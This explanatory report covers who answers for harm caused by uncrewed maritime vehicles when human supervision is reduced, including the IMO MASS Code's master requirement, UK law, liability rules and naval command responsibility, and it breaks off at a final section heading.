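# Human accountability for autonomous maritime robots when supervision is reduced

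## What are maritime robots, and why do their operators stop supervising them?

A maritime robot is an uncrewed vehicle, on or under the water, that carries out at least part of its mission without moment-to-moment human control. Oceanographers use these robots to measure temperature, salinity and carbon dioxide, survey firms to map the seabed, and navies to find mines and gather intelligence. People set the task, but for much of the mission they may be unable to see what the vehicle is doing or to stop it, which makes it harder to establish who should answer for any harm.

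Supervision means that a person is following the mission and has both the information and the means to intervene. An operator who has a live picture but no working command link, or a working stop button but no picture, is not supervising.

### The vehicles

An autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) runs without a tether and is out of contact for most of its mission. Navies usually call it an unmanned underwater vehicle (UUV). One example is Redwing, a glider built by Teledyne Marine and Rutgers University, which left Massachusetts in October 2025 to travel around the world. Levanduski (2026), in *Autonomous Underwater Robot Begins Its 5+ Year Journey To Circumnavigate The Globe*, reports that it is planned to cover 73,000 kilometres in about five years, at an average of 0.75 knots. Redwing surfaces every 8 to 12 hours to connect to a satellite. At that speed, it travels roughly 11 to 17 kilometres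 between contacts, diving, climbing, keeping its course and taking measurements with nobody monitoring it.

An uncrewed surface vehicle (USV) is a boat or ship with nobody aboard. On 19 September 2026, the first of four Saildrones, wind-propelled USVs with solar-powered electronics, left Hobart in Tasmania to circle Antarctica and measure how much carbon dioxide the Southern Ocean absorbs. The US ocean and weather agency, NOAA, calls these boats "remotely controlled" in *Saildrone research fleet to circle Antarctica for 5 years*. Its Australian partner calls them "autonomous", according to Xinhua's *Ocean drones deployed to monitor Southern Ocean carbon uptake* (2026). Both can be right if people ashore choose the course and the boat does the sailing. Neither term specifies how often a person is watching during the circuit of some 22,000 kilometres.

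Some USVs are closer to ships. The Saildrone Surveyor is 20 metres long, has a diesel engine as well as a wing, and can stay at sea for months. *Woolpert & Saildrone to Deploy Surveyor Uncrewed Surface Vehicle for NOAA*, a company press release carried by The Maritime Executive, describes its work as autonomous mapping of 13,000 square nautical miles of ocean near the Mariana Islands. Navies are buying larger vessels too. A notice beside Shephard Media's *Unsettled waters in the North* reports that HII, Saronic and Galliano Marine Services have won US Navy production contracts for medium uncrewed surface vessels. In merchant shipping, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, uses the term maritime autonomous surface ship (MASS) for a ship that can to some degree operate independently of human interaction. In May 2026 it adopted a non-mandatory safety code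 for these ships, the MASS Code. When a ship has no crew, either the ship itself or somebody ashore, using a communications link, must keep a lookout, give way to other traffic and look after the engines.

### Forms of supervision

In *Ethics of marine robots*, Larbey, Studley and colleagues (2021) reviewed the ethical problems of ocean-going research robots for the UK's National Oceanography Centre. They sort human control by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop", the cycle in which a machine senses, decides and acts. They use "in the loop" broadly, to cover both a pilot who checks settings before a dive and a monitor who steps in only if something goes wrong. A stricter classification separates the cases by what the person has to do.

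- In the loop, a person approves each action before the vehicle takes it. The vehicle might propose a change of course, with a reason, and wait for a yes or no.
- On the loop, the vehicle acts without asking. A person watches and can veto or take over.
- Out of the loop, a person gives orders beforehand and learns the result later.

A single vehicle can take more than one of these forms during a mission, so they describe stages of a mission better than types of machine. Larbey and colleagues give the example of Mesobot, a vehicle for following swimming animals. It starts a dive on a tether, powered and controlled from a ship, and later operates underwater without human control.

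A survey beneath an ice shelf could use all three. The pilot approves each step while the AUV is alongside the ship. Once the AUV has dived, the ship tracks it by sound and the pilot can order it back. Beyond the range of that signal, the AUV operates without the pilot. SciTechDaily's *Revolutionary Submarine Mysteriously Disappears Without a Trace* reports that Ran, an AUV that the University of Gothenburg operated in Antarctica, could spend more than 24 hours out of contact. Over 27 days, Ran travelled more than 1,000 kilometres and went as far as 17 kilometres into the cavity under the Dotson Ice Shelf. It vanished in January 2024 on a later mission under the ice.

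Control can also pass back to a person partway through a mission, and two vehicles on the same mission can be under different forms of control at the same time. *Shared Autonomy through LLMs and Reinforcement Learning* (Caissutti, Marinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of this for ship hull inspection, with one real AUV in a lake and one simulated AUV. The operator typed a goal in ordinary language, such as inspecting the port side, and a language model turned it into tasks. When the operator picked up the joystick, the lead vehicle switched from autonomous to manual mode. The second vehicle kept formation using a policy it had learned by trial and error in training, and nobody steered it. The evidence is thin because the paper reports only qualitative results and the simulated link between the vehicles left out the physics of underwater sound. Still, the trial shows why a claim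 that a mission "was supervised" needs to specify which vehicle was supervised and when.

### Why supervision shrinks at sea

Seawater absorbs radio waves over short distances, so an AUV loses satellite navigation and ordinary radio almost as soon as it dives. A cable gets around this, but Larbey and colleagues note that it limits depth, needs a boat nearby and is impractical over long distances. Without a cable, operators have to rely on sound. Meteorological Technology International's *Sonardyne provides navigation support to BAS GIANT climate mission studying Greenland's glaciers* reports that the British Antarctic Survey planned to have its ship track several AUVs acoustically, including Boaty McBoatface, on a mission to Greenland's glaciers in summer 2026.

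Sound travels through seawater at about 1,500 metres per second, so an acoustic message from an AUV 10 kilometres away takes about 6.7 seconds to reach the ship. The reply takes another 6.7 seconds. If the operator needs 10 seconds to read the message and decide, the command arrives about 23 seconds after the event. By then, an AUV moving at 1.5 metres per second (about 3 knots) has travelled about 35 metres.

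This delay weakens some forms of supervision more than others. A vehicle that can hover can still request approval and wait, though waiting uses time and battery. An operator's veto arrives too late to stop anything that happens in less than 23 seconds.

Acoustic links also carry little data. Their rates vary widely with range, water and equipment, but at an assumed 1,000 bits per second, a one-megabyte photograph (8 million bits) takes more than two hours to arrive. An operator on such a link can follow position, depth, battery level and fault codes, but cannot see what is in front of the vehicle. Operators often need that view to judge whether to stop it.

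Surface vessels can use radio and satellites, but these links can fail or run out of capacity. In August 2025 a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite network, cut off two dozen uncrewed US Navy boats off California, leaving them bobbing in the water and halting a test for almost an hour. This was tolerable in a test area but would be much worse in a busy strait. Marine Link's *Starlink Outage Exposes Pentagon's Growing Reliance on SpaceX* (2026), a Reuters investigation based partly on internal Navy documents, also describes tests in April 2025 in which the network struggled to carry the data for several vehicles at once.

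Navies sometimes cut the link on purpose. An enemy can locate a warship by its transmissions, so warships sometimes keep radio silence, and a robot working with them has to do the same. In *Run-Time Ethics Checking for Autonomous Unmanned Vehicles*, written at the US Naval Postgraduate School, Brutzman, Davis and colleagues (2013) point out that human military units often coordinate loosely while following strict rules of engagement, the orders that set out when they may use force. The researchers want uncrewed vehicles to work the same way.

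Constant supervision also takes a lot of staff time. Watching one glider continuously for five years takes about 43,800 hours, which is about five full-time staff working 1,700 hours a year each. They would be watching a vehicle that moves more slowly than a person walks and that they could contact only two or three times a day. Much of the appeal of a maritime robot is avoiding this work. The obvious way to save time is to give one operator several vessels. But an operator who divides an hour evenly among six boats gives each of them ten minutes, and every added boat takes a share of the same communications link. Caissutti and colleagues present minimal intervention as an advantage of their design, which they intend for larger fleets.

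Some of these reasons excuse the operator more than others. Nobody can watch an AUV under 17 kilometres of ice shelf, although somebody decided to send it there. An organisation that assigns six boats to one person could have chosen to staff them differently.

### What "ethical behaviour" means for a robot

The word "ethical" may suggest a machine with a conscience. For a maritime robot it covers something more modest, namely conduct that people could reasonably demand of a crewed vessel doing the same job:

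- avoiding collisions, including with small fishing boats and their nets;
- helping people in distress, even if a vehicle with no crew can do little more than report a liferaft and stay near it;
- sparing people whom the law of war protects, such as civilians and enemies who have surrendered;
- protecting the environment, for instance by staying clear of a reef or a marine reserve;
- obeying lawful orders, and the limits that come with them.

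Brutzman and colleagues draw on decades of building maritime robots to argue that the robots can behave ethically in useful ways without human-like judgment. They attach constraints to ordinary mission orders. In one of their examples, an enemy submarine enters a prohibited marine reserve to escape a UUV. Without weighing the value of the reserve, the UUV's software detects that following would breach a constraint. It then either abandons the mission or, if it has a working communications link, refers the decision to a human commander.

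The approach suits limits that can be checked with a sensor and a chart, but it works less well where someone has to interpret the situation. In *The Impact of the Development of Maritime Autonomous Systems*, a study of the ethics of war at sea from about 2018, the Romanian naval officer Tănăsescu gives the example of an enemy ship that wants to surrender. Its crew may signal by radio, flags or lights, and he thought autonomous systems could not recognise all of these signals. He also doubted that a robot could judge whether an attack is proportionate, because that depends on context the robot cannot perceive.

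Brutzman and colleagues consider the underwater environment relatively free of moral hazards compared with land or air, and Tănăsescu observes that there are few civilian submarines to mistake for military ones. These points are reasonable for a UUV in deep water, but they apply much less to a USV among ferries and fishing boats. Even underwater, Larbey and colleagues imagine a research robot tangling in a net or sinking onto a coral reef.

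### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People often use "responsibility", "accountability" and "liability" interchangeably. A person is responsible for an act or outcome when it is properly attributed to them, either morally or because of their office. Accountability is the obligation to explain an outcome to others and bear the consequences. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or accept punishment, and it can exist without moral fault.

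An Argo float is a drifting instrument that measures the ocean and reports by satellite, and nobody can control it after release. Larbey and colleagues ask who is responsible if a float drifts into a shipping lane and a commercial vessel collides with it.

Suppose the collision damages the vessel. If the scientist released the float despite having a forecast that it would drift into the lane, she is responsible. If the forecast was sound but the current was unusual, it is hard to hold her responsible. Her institute is accountable in both cases: it has to explain what happened and perhaps change where it releases floats. A court might also hold the institute liable for the repairs, perhaps without finding that anyone was careless, depending on the law that applies. The shipowner could then receive an explanation and compensation even though no person is responsible for the collision.

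Larbey and colleagues treat responsibility largely as a matter of clarifying who is accountable, without making these distinctions. Writing in 2021, before the MASS Code, they listed an accompanying diver, a remote operator and the author of the algorithm among the people who might answer for a UUV's commands, and called the question formally unanswered. They insisted that people must be able to identify the chain of actions behind any harm so that they can prevent a repetition. Such a record would help an institute explain its actions, but it would not settle whether anyone was to blame.

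The float is an extreme case of a difficulty common to all unsupervised maritime robots. People exercise most of their authority before launch, when they choose the vehicle, task, route and limits. Any harm comes hours or months later, in circumstances they may not have foreseen. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when someone ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for being responsible. Brutzman and colleagues try to prevent such a gap by focusing on the period before launch, when people still have full control. They require a human specialist to understand, test and approve the mission orders during that period, and then to answer for any errors in them.

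## Who is responsible for an uncrewed merchant ship or workboat?

Every crewed merchant ship has a master, who has overall command of the ship and responsibility for it. The code that the International Maritime Organization (IMO) adopted in May 2026 keeps this role for ships with nobody aboard and allows the master to work ashore. After an accident, investigators will therefore always be able to identify the master. It is much less certain that the master could have prevented the accident or that the victims will be compensated.

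### The rules for a crewed ship

The master decides how to navigate the ship and what to do in an emergency. The company that operates the ship, often its owner or a hired manager, runs a safety management system under the International Safety Management (ISM) Code, which covers procedures, training, maintenance and a way for people on board to report problems to senior managers. But the Code gives the master overriding authority over safety and pollution prevention, and the Safety of Life at Sea Convention (SOLAS), the main treaty on ship safety, forbids owners and charterers to obstruct the master's safety decisions. For example, a manager worried about a delivery date cannot overrule a master who turns away from a storm.

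The flag state, the country where the ship is registered, certifies the ship, checks the company's system and investigates serious accidents. Article 94 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS) requires it to ensure that a qualified master and officers are in charge of each ship.

Liability for a collision generally depends on fault. The 1910 Collision Convention, which many maritime countries apply, divides the damage in proportion to each ship's fault. Suppose ship A suffers £1 million of damage and ship B £3 million, and a court finds A 60% to blame. A's owner owes B's owner 60% of £3 million, or £1.8 million, and B's owner owes A's owner 40% of £1 million, or £400,000. A's owner therefore pays the difference, £1.4 million. The owner normally pays for damage caused by the carelessness of the master and crew, so a victim rarely needs to sue the master personally.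 In most countries the owner can also limit its total liability to an amount based on the ship's tonnage.

Under the 1910 convention, each side bears its own loss if nobody was at fault or if the cause remains in doubt. The cause is more likely to remain in doubt when a ship's decisions are hard to reconstruct.

### Rules that assume people on board

Rule 5 of the international collision regulations (COLREGs) requires every vessel to keep a proper lookout "by sight and hearing" as well as by all other suitable means. On a narrow reading, only a person can see or hear, so software with a camera and a microphone is not keeping a lookout. On a broader reading, the rule's purpose is a full appraisal of the risk of collision, so any arrangement that achieves this complies. A person ashore with a good video and sound feed could arguably meet the requirement under either reading, but a ship that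 nobody is watching could comply only under the broader one.

Rule 2 is harder to automate. It holds the owner, master and crew to the precautions that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require, and it allows a departure from the other rules to avoid immediate danger. A programmer can encode a duty to give way to a ship on the starboard side, but courts judge good seamanship afterwards by asking what a competent mariner would have done, for instance on meeting a cluster of small boats whose crews were hauling in nets. The wording is also a problem because a remote operator who works for a contractor is not obviously the owner, the master or a member of the crew.

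Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, an uncrewed ship must still comply with the COLREGs and has no privilege over conventional ships, so a ferry does not have to keep clear of it merely because nobody is aboard. The Code does allow remote operators to keep a watch from a remote operations centre, a place away from the ship where people can operate some or all of its functions.

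The Code also lets a flag state treat the centre as a location directly associated with the ship's bridge. This is meant to bring remote operators under the watchkeeping provisions of the STCW Convention, the treaty on seafarers' training and certification. MarineLink reported that IMO's safety committee had earlier noted that the Convention did not apply to masters and operators ashore, and that the new code would have to set their training requirements itself. In May 2026, one delegation objected to the change, arguing that there was too little experience with remote centres to decide whether they could count as part of the bridge, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee kept the provision, but as an option for each flag state. A court in another country applying Rule 5 after a collision might still take the narrow reading of "sight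 and hearing".

The duty to rescue also assumes people on board. Article 98 of UNCLOS obliges flag states to require masters to help anyone found in danger of being lost at sea, and to go as fast as possible to people they learn are in distress. Masters have these duties only where they can act without serious danger to the ship, crew or passengers, and they must go to a distant casualty only if that can reasonably be expected of them. SOLAS contains a similar duty, and a master who is unable to help, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log.

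Chapter 21 of the Code makes it difficult for a company to use this flexibility to argue that an uncrewed ship can never reasonably rescue anyone. IMO gives the duty to the master of an uncrewed ship and asks for a ship-specific plan that enables the master to carry it out. Rescue equipment should be safe to use with or without a crew. The ship should be able to accommodate survivors until it can deliver them to a place of safety, and they should have a way to talk to the remote centre. The ship is therefore expected to do more than report a liferaft and stay near it, although nobody aboard can climb down to an unconscious swimmer.

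Chapter 14 requires the master to be physically on board whenever crew or other persons are on board, with no exception for survivors. Read literally, this means that an uncrewed ship that picks up a swimmer immediately needs a master on board. That is very unlikely to be the intent, since under Chapter 21, survivors are expected to communicate with people ashore. The sensible reading is that the master may stay in the centre until the ship lands the survivors, but a flag state would do well to settle this in the rescue plan before the ship sails.

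### A human master in every mode of operation

Paragraph 8.7.3 of the Code contains the central rule. There should be a human master responsible for the ship, whatever its mode of operation, and the master should have the means to intervene when necessary. An IMO working group had already agreed on this in April 2023, three years before the Code's adoption. Chapter 14 adds the details:

- The master is responsible for the safe operation of the ship at all times.
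- The master may be on board or at a remote operations centre, but has to be on board if anyone else is.
- Several masters may take turns on one voyage, with only one responsible at any given time.
- Before taking over, a new master needs enough time and information to understand the situation and to be fully familiar with the ship and the centre.

The IMO's adopted Code for autonomous ships defines modes of operation, which record whether each function is autonomous or remotely operated and whether people are on board. It does not rank ships by level of autonomy, as press accounts often do. MarineLink's *IMO Adopts Global Code for Autonomous Ships* describes a range from automation with a crew on board, through remote control with or without a crew, to ships that make decisions independently. Other accounts list four degrees of autonomy, following an earlier IMO study.

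The company has to describe which functions are autonomous, which human or software agent performs each one, who supervises it and from where. These arrangements can change during a voyage. A ship might leave harbour with an operator ashore steering it, cross open water under autonomous navigation, and have a master on board for a difficult approach. This description is more useful for accountability than a single automation level for the whole ship, such as "degree three", because an investigator needs to know who was in charge of a function such as steering at a given moment. It also means that there is no level of automation at which the ship stops having a master.

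The Code gives the master specific decisions to answer for. Before an autonomous navigation system uses or changes a voyage plan, the master should verify and approve it. The system should alert the master when conditions require a departure from the plan, and the master should have access to all the ship's alerts at all times. A flag state can agree to waive the chapters that contain the voyage plan provisions, depending on how the ship will operate, but the master's access to alerts is in a part of the Code that applies in all cases.

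### How the duties divide

The master works with a remote operator, whom IMO defines as a qualified person employed or engaged to operate some or all of the ship's functions from a remote centre. Everyone who manages the ship's operations, on board or ashore, should be able to understand what the system is reporting, supervise it and check its decisions as appropriate, and override it if required. These requirements do not establish whether a person watching a screen can take over in time, though the Code asks for people who are "able and prepared" to do so.

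| Who | Main duties under the Code |
|---|---|
| Master | Is responsible for safe operation at all times; approves the voyage plan; helps people in distress |
| Remote operator | Operates assigned functions and keeps watch from the centre; holds qualifications no lower than the STCW Convention requires |
| Company | Runs a safety management system for the ship and the centre; documents who does which tasks; protects the master's overriding authority |
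| Remote operations centre | Holds a certificate and a manning document for each ship it operates; provides enough qualified staff; ensures that only one location has control at a time |
| Flag state | Approves the ship, the centre and the staffing |

The Code lets the company have a separate remote operation management company run the centre, with its own safety management system and certificates. The owner, the company responsible for the ship's safety system, the employer of the remote operators and the supplier of the navigation software could then be four different businesses. To deal with this, the Code requires the company to document the division of tasks and the centre's certificate to set out how the two safety systems relate. Good documents will help an investigator, but each business has an interest in writing them so that they assign the difficult duties to another business.

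A joint working group of IMO's safety, legal and facilitation committees agreed in May 2024 that a master can delegate certain tasks but not overriding responsibility and authority (*Report of the MSC-LEG-FAL Joint Working Group on Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, 2024). It did not list those tasks. IMO records that the safety committee decided in May 2026 that the Code did not need separate provisions on delegation at this stage. If a master lets an operator handle all collision avoidance overnight, the master remains responsible for the ship, but it is unclear whether that was proper delegation or neglect of duty.

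### Several masters, several ships

The Code expressly allows several masters to share a voyage. A ten-day crossing with eight-hour shifts has 30 watches and 29 handovers. Some participants in the 2024 working group worried that frequent changes of master would make it difficult to fulfil the master's responsibility, although IMO notes that the ferry industry commonly works this way. The risk is that a problem builds up over several shifts. One master might accept a faulty radar as tolerable, the next might accept a higher speed, and the third would be in charge when the ship hits something. The rule of one master at a time immediately identifies the third master but does much less to reveal what the other two decided.

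The joint working group's report does not settle whether one master may command several ships at once, and the Code's chapters on manning and remote operations neither permit nor forbid it. IMO clearly expects one centre to operate several ships, however. Such a centre needs a separate manning document for each ship and a joint watchkeeping plan approved by every flag state concerned. Screens may show alerts from several ships if operators can sort them by ship and pass some to another workstation. If a second ship joins a centre that has approval for one, the flag state may have to review the assumptions behind that approval.

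None of this means that the same person may be master of both ships. The emergency provisions count against it, because under them dedicated operators, including the master, should be able to take control of the ship after an emergency alarm until the emergency is over. A master who spends an hour dealing with a fire on one ship cannot effectively command the other during that time. It seems that a flag state should at least require a relief master to take over the second ship at once in an emergency before it approves such an arrangement.

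### When the centre is in another country

If a ship flies the Liberian flag and its master works from a centre in Norway, Liberia can refuse or withdraw the centre's certificate for that ship. But Liberian officials need Norway's cooperation to enter the centre and question its staff, because it is on Norwegian territory.

Delegations raised this problem in the joint working group. One pointed out that a remote centre, unlike a ship, cannot count as an extension of the flag state's territory. Another recalled the trouble that complicated jurisdictional arrangements had already caused seafarers. IMO's legal committee had favoured using the ISM Code as a model for overseeing the centres and had identified no specific legal obstacle, though it accepted that the flag state and the host state would need to arrange for effective oversight. The working group saw no need to take the concerns further,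 according to IMO.

Under this system, the flag state has strong power over a centre before an accident, because no centre should operate a ship without a certificate. After an accident, the flag state depends on agreements that the Code does not provide. Countries that plan to host centres for foreign ships would be wise to agree in advance on access to premises, witnesses and records.

### Which ships the Code covers, and when it will bind them

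The MASS Code applies to cargo ships under chapter I of SOLAS, which broadly means cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more on international voyages. Even for these, it applies only where the flag state considers compliance with other rules impracticable or insufficient. It excludes high-speed cargo craft, warships, naval auxiliaries and government ships on non-commercial service. IMO invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to smaller ships. The 20-metre Saildrone Surveyor is far too small for the Code to cover unless a government decides to apply it, and AUVs are not surface ships.

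The Code is also voluntary, and its provisions use "should" throughout. It took effect on 1 July 2026. IMO (2026) expects to adopt a binding version by 1 July 2030, which would enter into force on 1 January 2032. MarineLink describes a voluntary period of "at least two years", which is accurate but easy to misread, since the period would last five and a half years on this timetable.

Several delegations thought entry into force in 2032 was unrealistic and suggested 2036. IMO reports that the committee's working group conceded 2032 was ambitious, kept 2030 as the target for adoption and recognised that it might have to revisit the date. The group also ran out of time to discuss a framework for the "experience-building phase", in which governments are to gather evidence from real operations before IMO drafts the binding code. That work passed to the committee's next session, scheduled for 14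 to 18 December 2026 (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). Until then, the targets remain 2030 for adoption and 2032 for entry into force, though a delay of a few years would not be surprising.

### Small craft under national law: the United Kingdom

For most USVs now in use, responsibility depends on the rules of the country that registers the boat or whose waters it enters. The United Kingdom, for example, has specific rules for small uncrewed boats. Edition 3 of its Workboat Code, in force since December 2023, covers commercial workboats and pilot boats under 24 metres in load line length, and includes an annex for remotely operated unmanned vessels. The annex therefore covers boats of a size that the MASS Code largely excludes, and the law requires certification under it, whereas the MASS Code only makes recommendations. But because the annex addresses remote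 operation, it may not be enough for a boat that chooses its own course for hours without an operator.

Older British law assigns responsibility more broadly than the MASS Code. The Merchant Shipping Act 1995 defines a master as anyone, except a pilot, who has "command or charge of a ship", with no requirement to be on board. Under the 1996 UK regulations that implement the COLREGs, the owner, the master and any person "for the time being responsible for the conduct of the vessel" are each guilty of an offence if the vessel breaks the rules. The last category fits a remote operator well, even one who works for a contractor. Anyone charged has a defence if they took all reasonable precautions. The 1995 Act also requires the owner to take all reasonable steps to ensure the ship is operated safely, which covers choices such as how many boats one operator must watch.

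Other provisions are poorly suited to uncrewed vessels. Section 58 of the Act, as Parliament passed it, punishes a master or seaman whose conduct endangers a ship or a life, but only for acts "while on board his ship or in its immediate vicinity". A master who falls asleep in an office 300 miles away would seem to escape it, though he could go to prison for doing the same on the bridge.

The Act also defines a ship as a vessel "used in navigation". In *R v Goodwin* (2005), the Court of Appeal held that a jet ski whose rider was not travelling anywhere did not qualify. The government has since extended the relevant offences to jet skis, but the case shows that liability can depend on this definition. A USV that carries equipment to a wind farm is fairly clearly navigating. Lawyers could argue either way about an AUV that glides up and down for a year to measure salinity.

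### Does naming a master secure accountability?

Suppose an uncrewed cargo ship is crossing a fishing ground at night under autonomous navigation. Its software wrongly classifies the radar echo of a small wooden boat as waves and raises no alert. The ship hits the boat and kills a fisherman. The master was on duty in a remote centre and followed every procedure.

There is a good case for holding the master to account. The master approved a route across the fishing ground, could have insisted on a slower speed or a human lookout by camera, and had the authority to refuse the company's preferred plan. Somebody has to explain these choices, and if the law named nobody, the company, the centre and the software supplier could each blame the others. Masters who know in advance that they will have to answer for a voyage also have a reason to reject one that is badly prepared, which makes the rule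 more useful than one that only helps afterwards.

The opposing argument is that the master had nothing to react to. The company bought the software, and perhaps decided how many screens the master had to watch. The Code makes the master responsible at all times, with no exception for a missing alert or a broken link. It also calls for the means to intervene, but a master who lacks them is still the master. A court or an employer could punish the master without changing any of the decisions that caused the death, and the company would in effect have hired someone to take the blame.

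Both arguments are partly right. Naming a master ensures that one person is accountable, in the sense of having to explain what happened, but it does not show that the death is properly attributable to that person. For the rule to work fairly, investigators must also examine the company's own choices, and the British duties on owners are a better basis for this than anything in the MASS Code. In any case, the fisherman's family needs compensation, which a master's salary is unlikely to cover.

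Under fault-based liability, the family has to show that someone was careless or that the ship broke the COLREGs. They can reasonably argue that a ship that fails to detect a boat was not keeping a proper lookout, in which case the owner may have to pay. But courts have traditionally looked for fault in what people did. If the software had passed its tests and the staff behaved sensibly, the owner can argue that no one was at fault. The main benefit of a fault-based claim is that it makes the parties examine how the accident happened.

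Strict liability would remove that argument, because the owner would have to pay without proof of fault. The Bunkers Convention of 2001 already makes shipowners strictly liable for pollution from a ship's fuel, with a few exceptions. In countries that apply it, the fisherman's family might have to prove fault to recover for his death, even though the cargo ship's owner would be liable for a fuel spill without such proof. According to IMO, one state at the May 2026 session wanted the MASS Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The preamble that the committee adopted does not mention liability.

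Strict liability seems the fairer rule for deaths and injuries, provided that a safety investigation still takes place, since a quick payment can otherwise end the search for the cause. Someone has to bear the loss from an accident that was nobody's fault. The owner chose to run the ship without a crew and can insure it, while the fisherman had no part in that choice. Applying strict liability to uncrewed ships alone still has serious drawbacks, because it would treat two identical collisions differently and could discourage owners from using an uncrewed ship even where it was safer.

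Product liability law would cover the manufacturer. In *IWG on MASS*, written for the Comité Maritime International, an association of maritime lawyers, Birch Reynardson (2023) asked whether the system manufacturer, the service company or the owner would be liable, and whether they could limit what they paid to third parties, but he did not offer an answer. In the European Union, a 2024 directive makes it explicit that software is a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under it, the fisherman's family could claim from the manufacturer without proving carelessness, but they would have to show that the software was defective, and one missed echo might not be enough. They could not claim for the boat under the directive, because it excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

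## Who is responsible for an uncrewed naval vessel?

The MASS Code excludes warships, so its rule that every ship needs a human master does not settle who is responsible for a naval robot. Under an older naval rule, the officer in command answers for whatever the command does. This makes it easy to identify a responsible officer after an accident or an unlawful attack, but proving that the officer committed a crime is much harder. Lawyers also disagree about whether a vessel with nobody aboard can be a warship.

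### The commander's duty of office

US Navy Regulations describe a commanding officer's responsibility for the command as "absolute". The officer can delegate navigation or engineering to subordinates but remains responsible for how they do the work. The duty covers equipment as well as people, so a captain who knowingly sails with a faulty radar is responsible for that too. The same duty therefore covers a naval robot, whether it is treated as a subordinate or as equipment.

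A captain's responsibility for a ship comes with command and does not depend on guilt. In June 2017 the destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided with a container ship off Japan while its captain was in his cabin, and seven sailors died. The Navy removed him from command that summer. It later brought criminal charges, but dropped them in 2019 and censured him instead. A navy can therefore end an officer's career over a failure without proving that it was a crime.

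Commanders also answer for units they cannot reach. A submarine on patrol may stay silent for weeks. The admiral who sent it answers for the choice of mission, the limits in its orders and the fitness of the boat and crew, while its captain answers for decisions made on patrol. A UUV has no captain, so either the officer who launches it makes those decisions in advance, through its mission orders, or they depend on the people who wrote and tested its software. The navy can discipline the officer, but a programmer who works for a contractor is outside the chain of command.

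### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Lawyers also use "command responsibility" for a narrower doctrine in criminal law. It makes a commander guilty of a war crime that somebody else committed, under three conditions:

- the people who committed it were subordinates under the commander's effective control;
- the commander knew about the crime or had reason to know;
- the commander failed to take reasonable measures to prevent it or to have the offenders punished.

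In the best-known case, a US military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita in 1945 over his troops' mass killings of civilians in the Philippines. He argued that the American advance had cut his communications and that he had neither ordered the killings nor known of them, but the commission sentenced him to death. Many lawyers have since criticised the verdict for coming close to convicting him for his rank alone, and later courts have put more weight on what the commander knew and could have done.

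The doctrine of command responsibility is hard to apply to an uncrewed vessel. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and a vessel that fires on a ferry because its software misread a radar echo has neither. There is then no subordinate's crime for the commander to have prevented, and punishing the vessel would be pointless. A legislature could extend the doctrine to machines by analogy, but courts would then be convicting commanders for failing to control their equipment, which offences such as dereliction of duty already cover.

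The people who prepare the vessel can still be the commander's subordinates. If a naval technician deliberately adds hospital ships to a target list and the commander finds out and does nothing, the ordinary doctrine of command responsibility applies.

A commander can also be guilty directly, for misusing the vessel. Schmitt and Goddard (2017), in *International Law and the Military Use of Unmanned Maritime Systems*, give the example of a USV that cannot tell warships from civilian vessels. Sending it to attack ships in a port that both use would be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, but using it against a convoy of enemy warships far out at sea could be lawful. States have to review new weapons before using them, and a reviewer may consider where the navy intends to use the weapon. A USV could therefore pass its review and still be unlawful to use in a busy strait, and the commander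 decides whether to send it there.

If a USV kills people and its commander knew that it could not distinguish its targets, there is a strong case for prosecuting the commander. If a test report had wrongly stated that it could, the commander probably lacked the necessary intent, and the testers may only have been careless. It is then possible that no one committed a crime. Cases like this give rise to the responsibility gap that the philosopher Robert Sparrow described for autonomous weapons.

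### Can a ship without a crew be a warship?

Article 29 of UNCLOS defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a state's armed forces and carries external marks of its nationality. The ship must also be under the command of a commissioned officer and "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". An uncrewed vessel can easily meet the conditions on ownership and markings, but whether it can meet those on the officer and the crew is disputed.

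Whether an uncrewed naval vessel counts as a warship makes little difference in peacetime. Schmitt and Goddard point out that other government ships on non-commercial service have almost the same immunity from boarding and seizure as warships, and can seize pirate ships if they are properly marked and authorised. The distinction matters in war, because only warships may exercise belligerent rights such as attacking the enemy, searching merchant ships and enforcing a blockade.

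Schmitt and Goddard concluded in 2017 that an uncrewed vessel cannot be a warship on a literal reading of the legal definition. They thought lawyers would have to stretch the idea of command to include remote control, and that a vessel with nobody aboard is plainly not "manned". They accepted that the law could change if enough states treated such vessels as warships.

Other lawyers read the article according to its purpose. *The Warship's Remote Operator* (Cheema and Sarandinaki, 2024), by two US Navy lawyers writing in a personal capacity, traces the wording to a 1907 convention on converting merchant ships into warships. The convention's drafters took a crew for granted. They wanted the ship to be under state oversight and military discipline, unlike the privateers of earlier wars, privately owned ships that attacked enemy trade. A remote commander and remote operators subject to military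 discipline would meet that aim. The 2022 edition of the US Navy's handbook on the law of naval operations likewise does not require the commanding officer or the crew to be on board.

This seems the better reading for a vessel that naval personnel operate by remote control, because somebody under discipline does each job that a crew would do. It is less convincing for a UUV that is out of contact for weeks. The officer who launched it is still in command in some sense, but it is hard to say who the crew is while nobody is operating it.

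The robot might also count as a device that a crewed warship deploys. When a warship sends an inflatable boat with a boarding party to search a merchant ship, the warship is exercising the right of search, and Schmitt and Goddard see no legal difference if it sends a USV to inspect the hull. A navy may also use a robot as a weapon wherever it could lawfully use a torpedo or mine. The weapon classification fits the boats packed with explosives that Ukraine has used against the Russian fleet.

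Responsibility is clearest on this reading, because the warship's captain answers for the device as for any other equipment. But Schmitt and Goddard add that the warship itself must still be exercising the right. A USV that a frigate launched an hour ago and is still directing meets this condition, but one that left a pier three weeks ago and is enforcing a blockade alone does not.

States have already argued about these categories. In December 2016, Chinese forces seized an underwater vehicle that a US government ship was operating about 50 nautical miles off the Philippines. The United States called it a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it about five days later without settling the legal question. German naval doctrine gave such a vehicle immunity if an immune ship was controlling it, whereas the United States claimed immunity regardless of which ship had launched it.

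### What the state answers for

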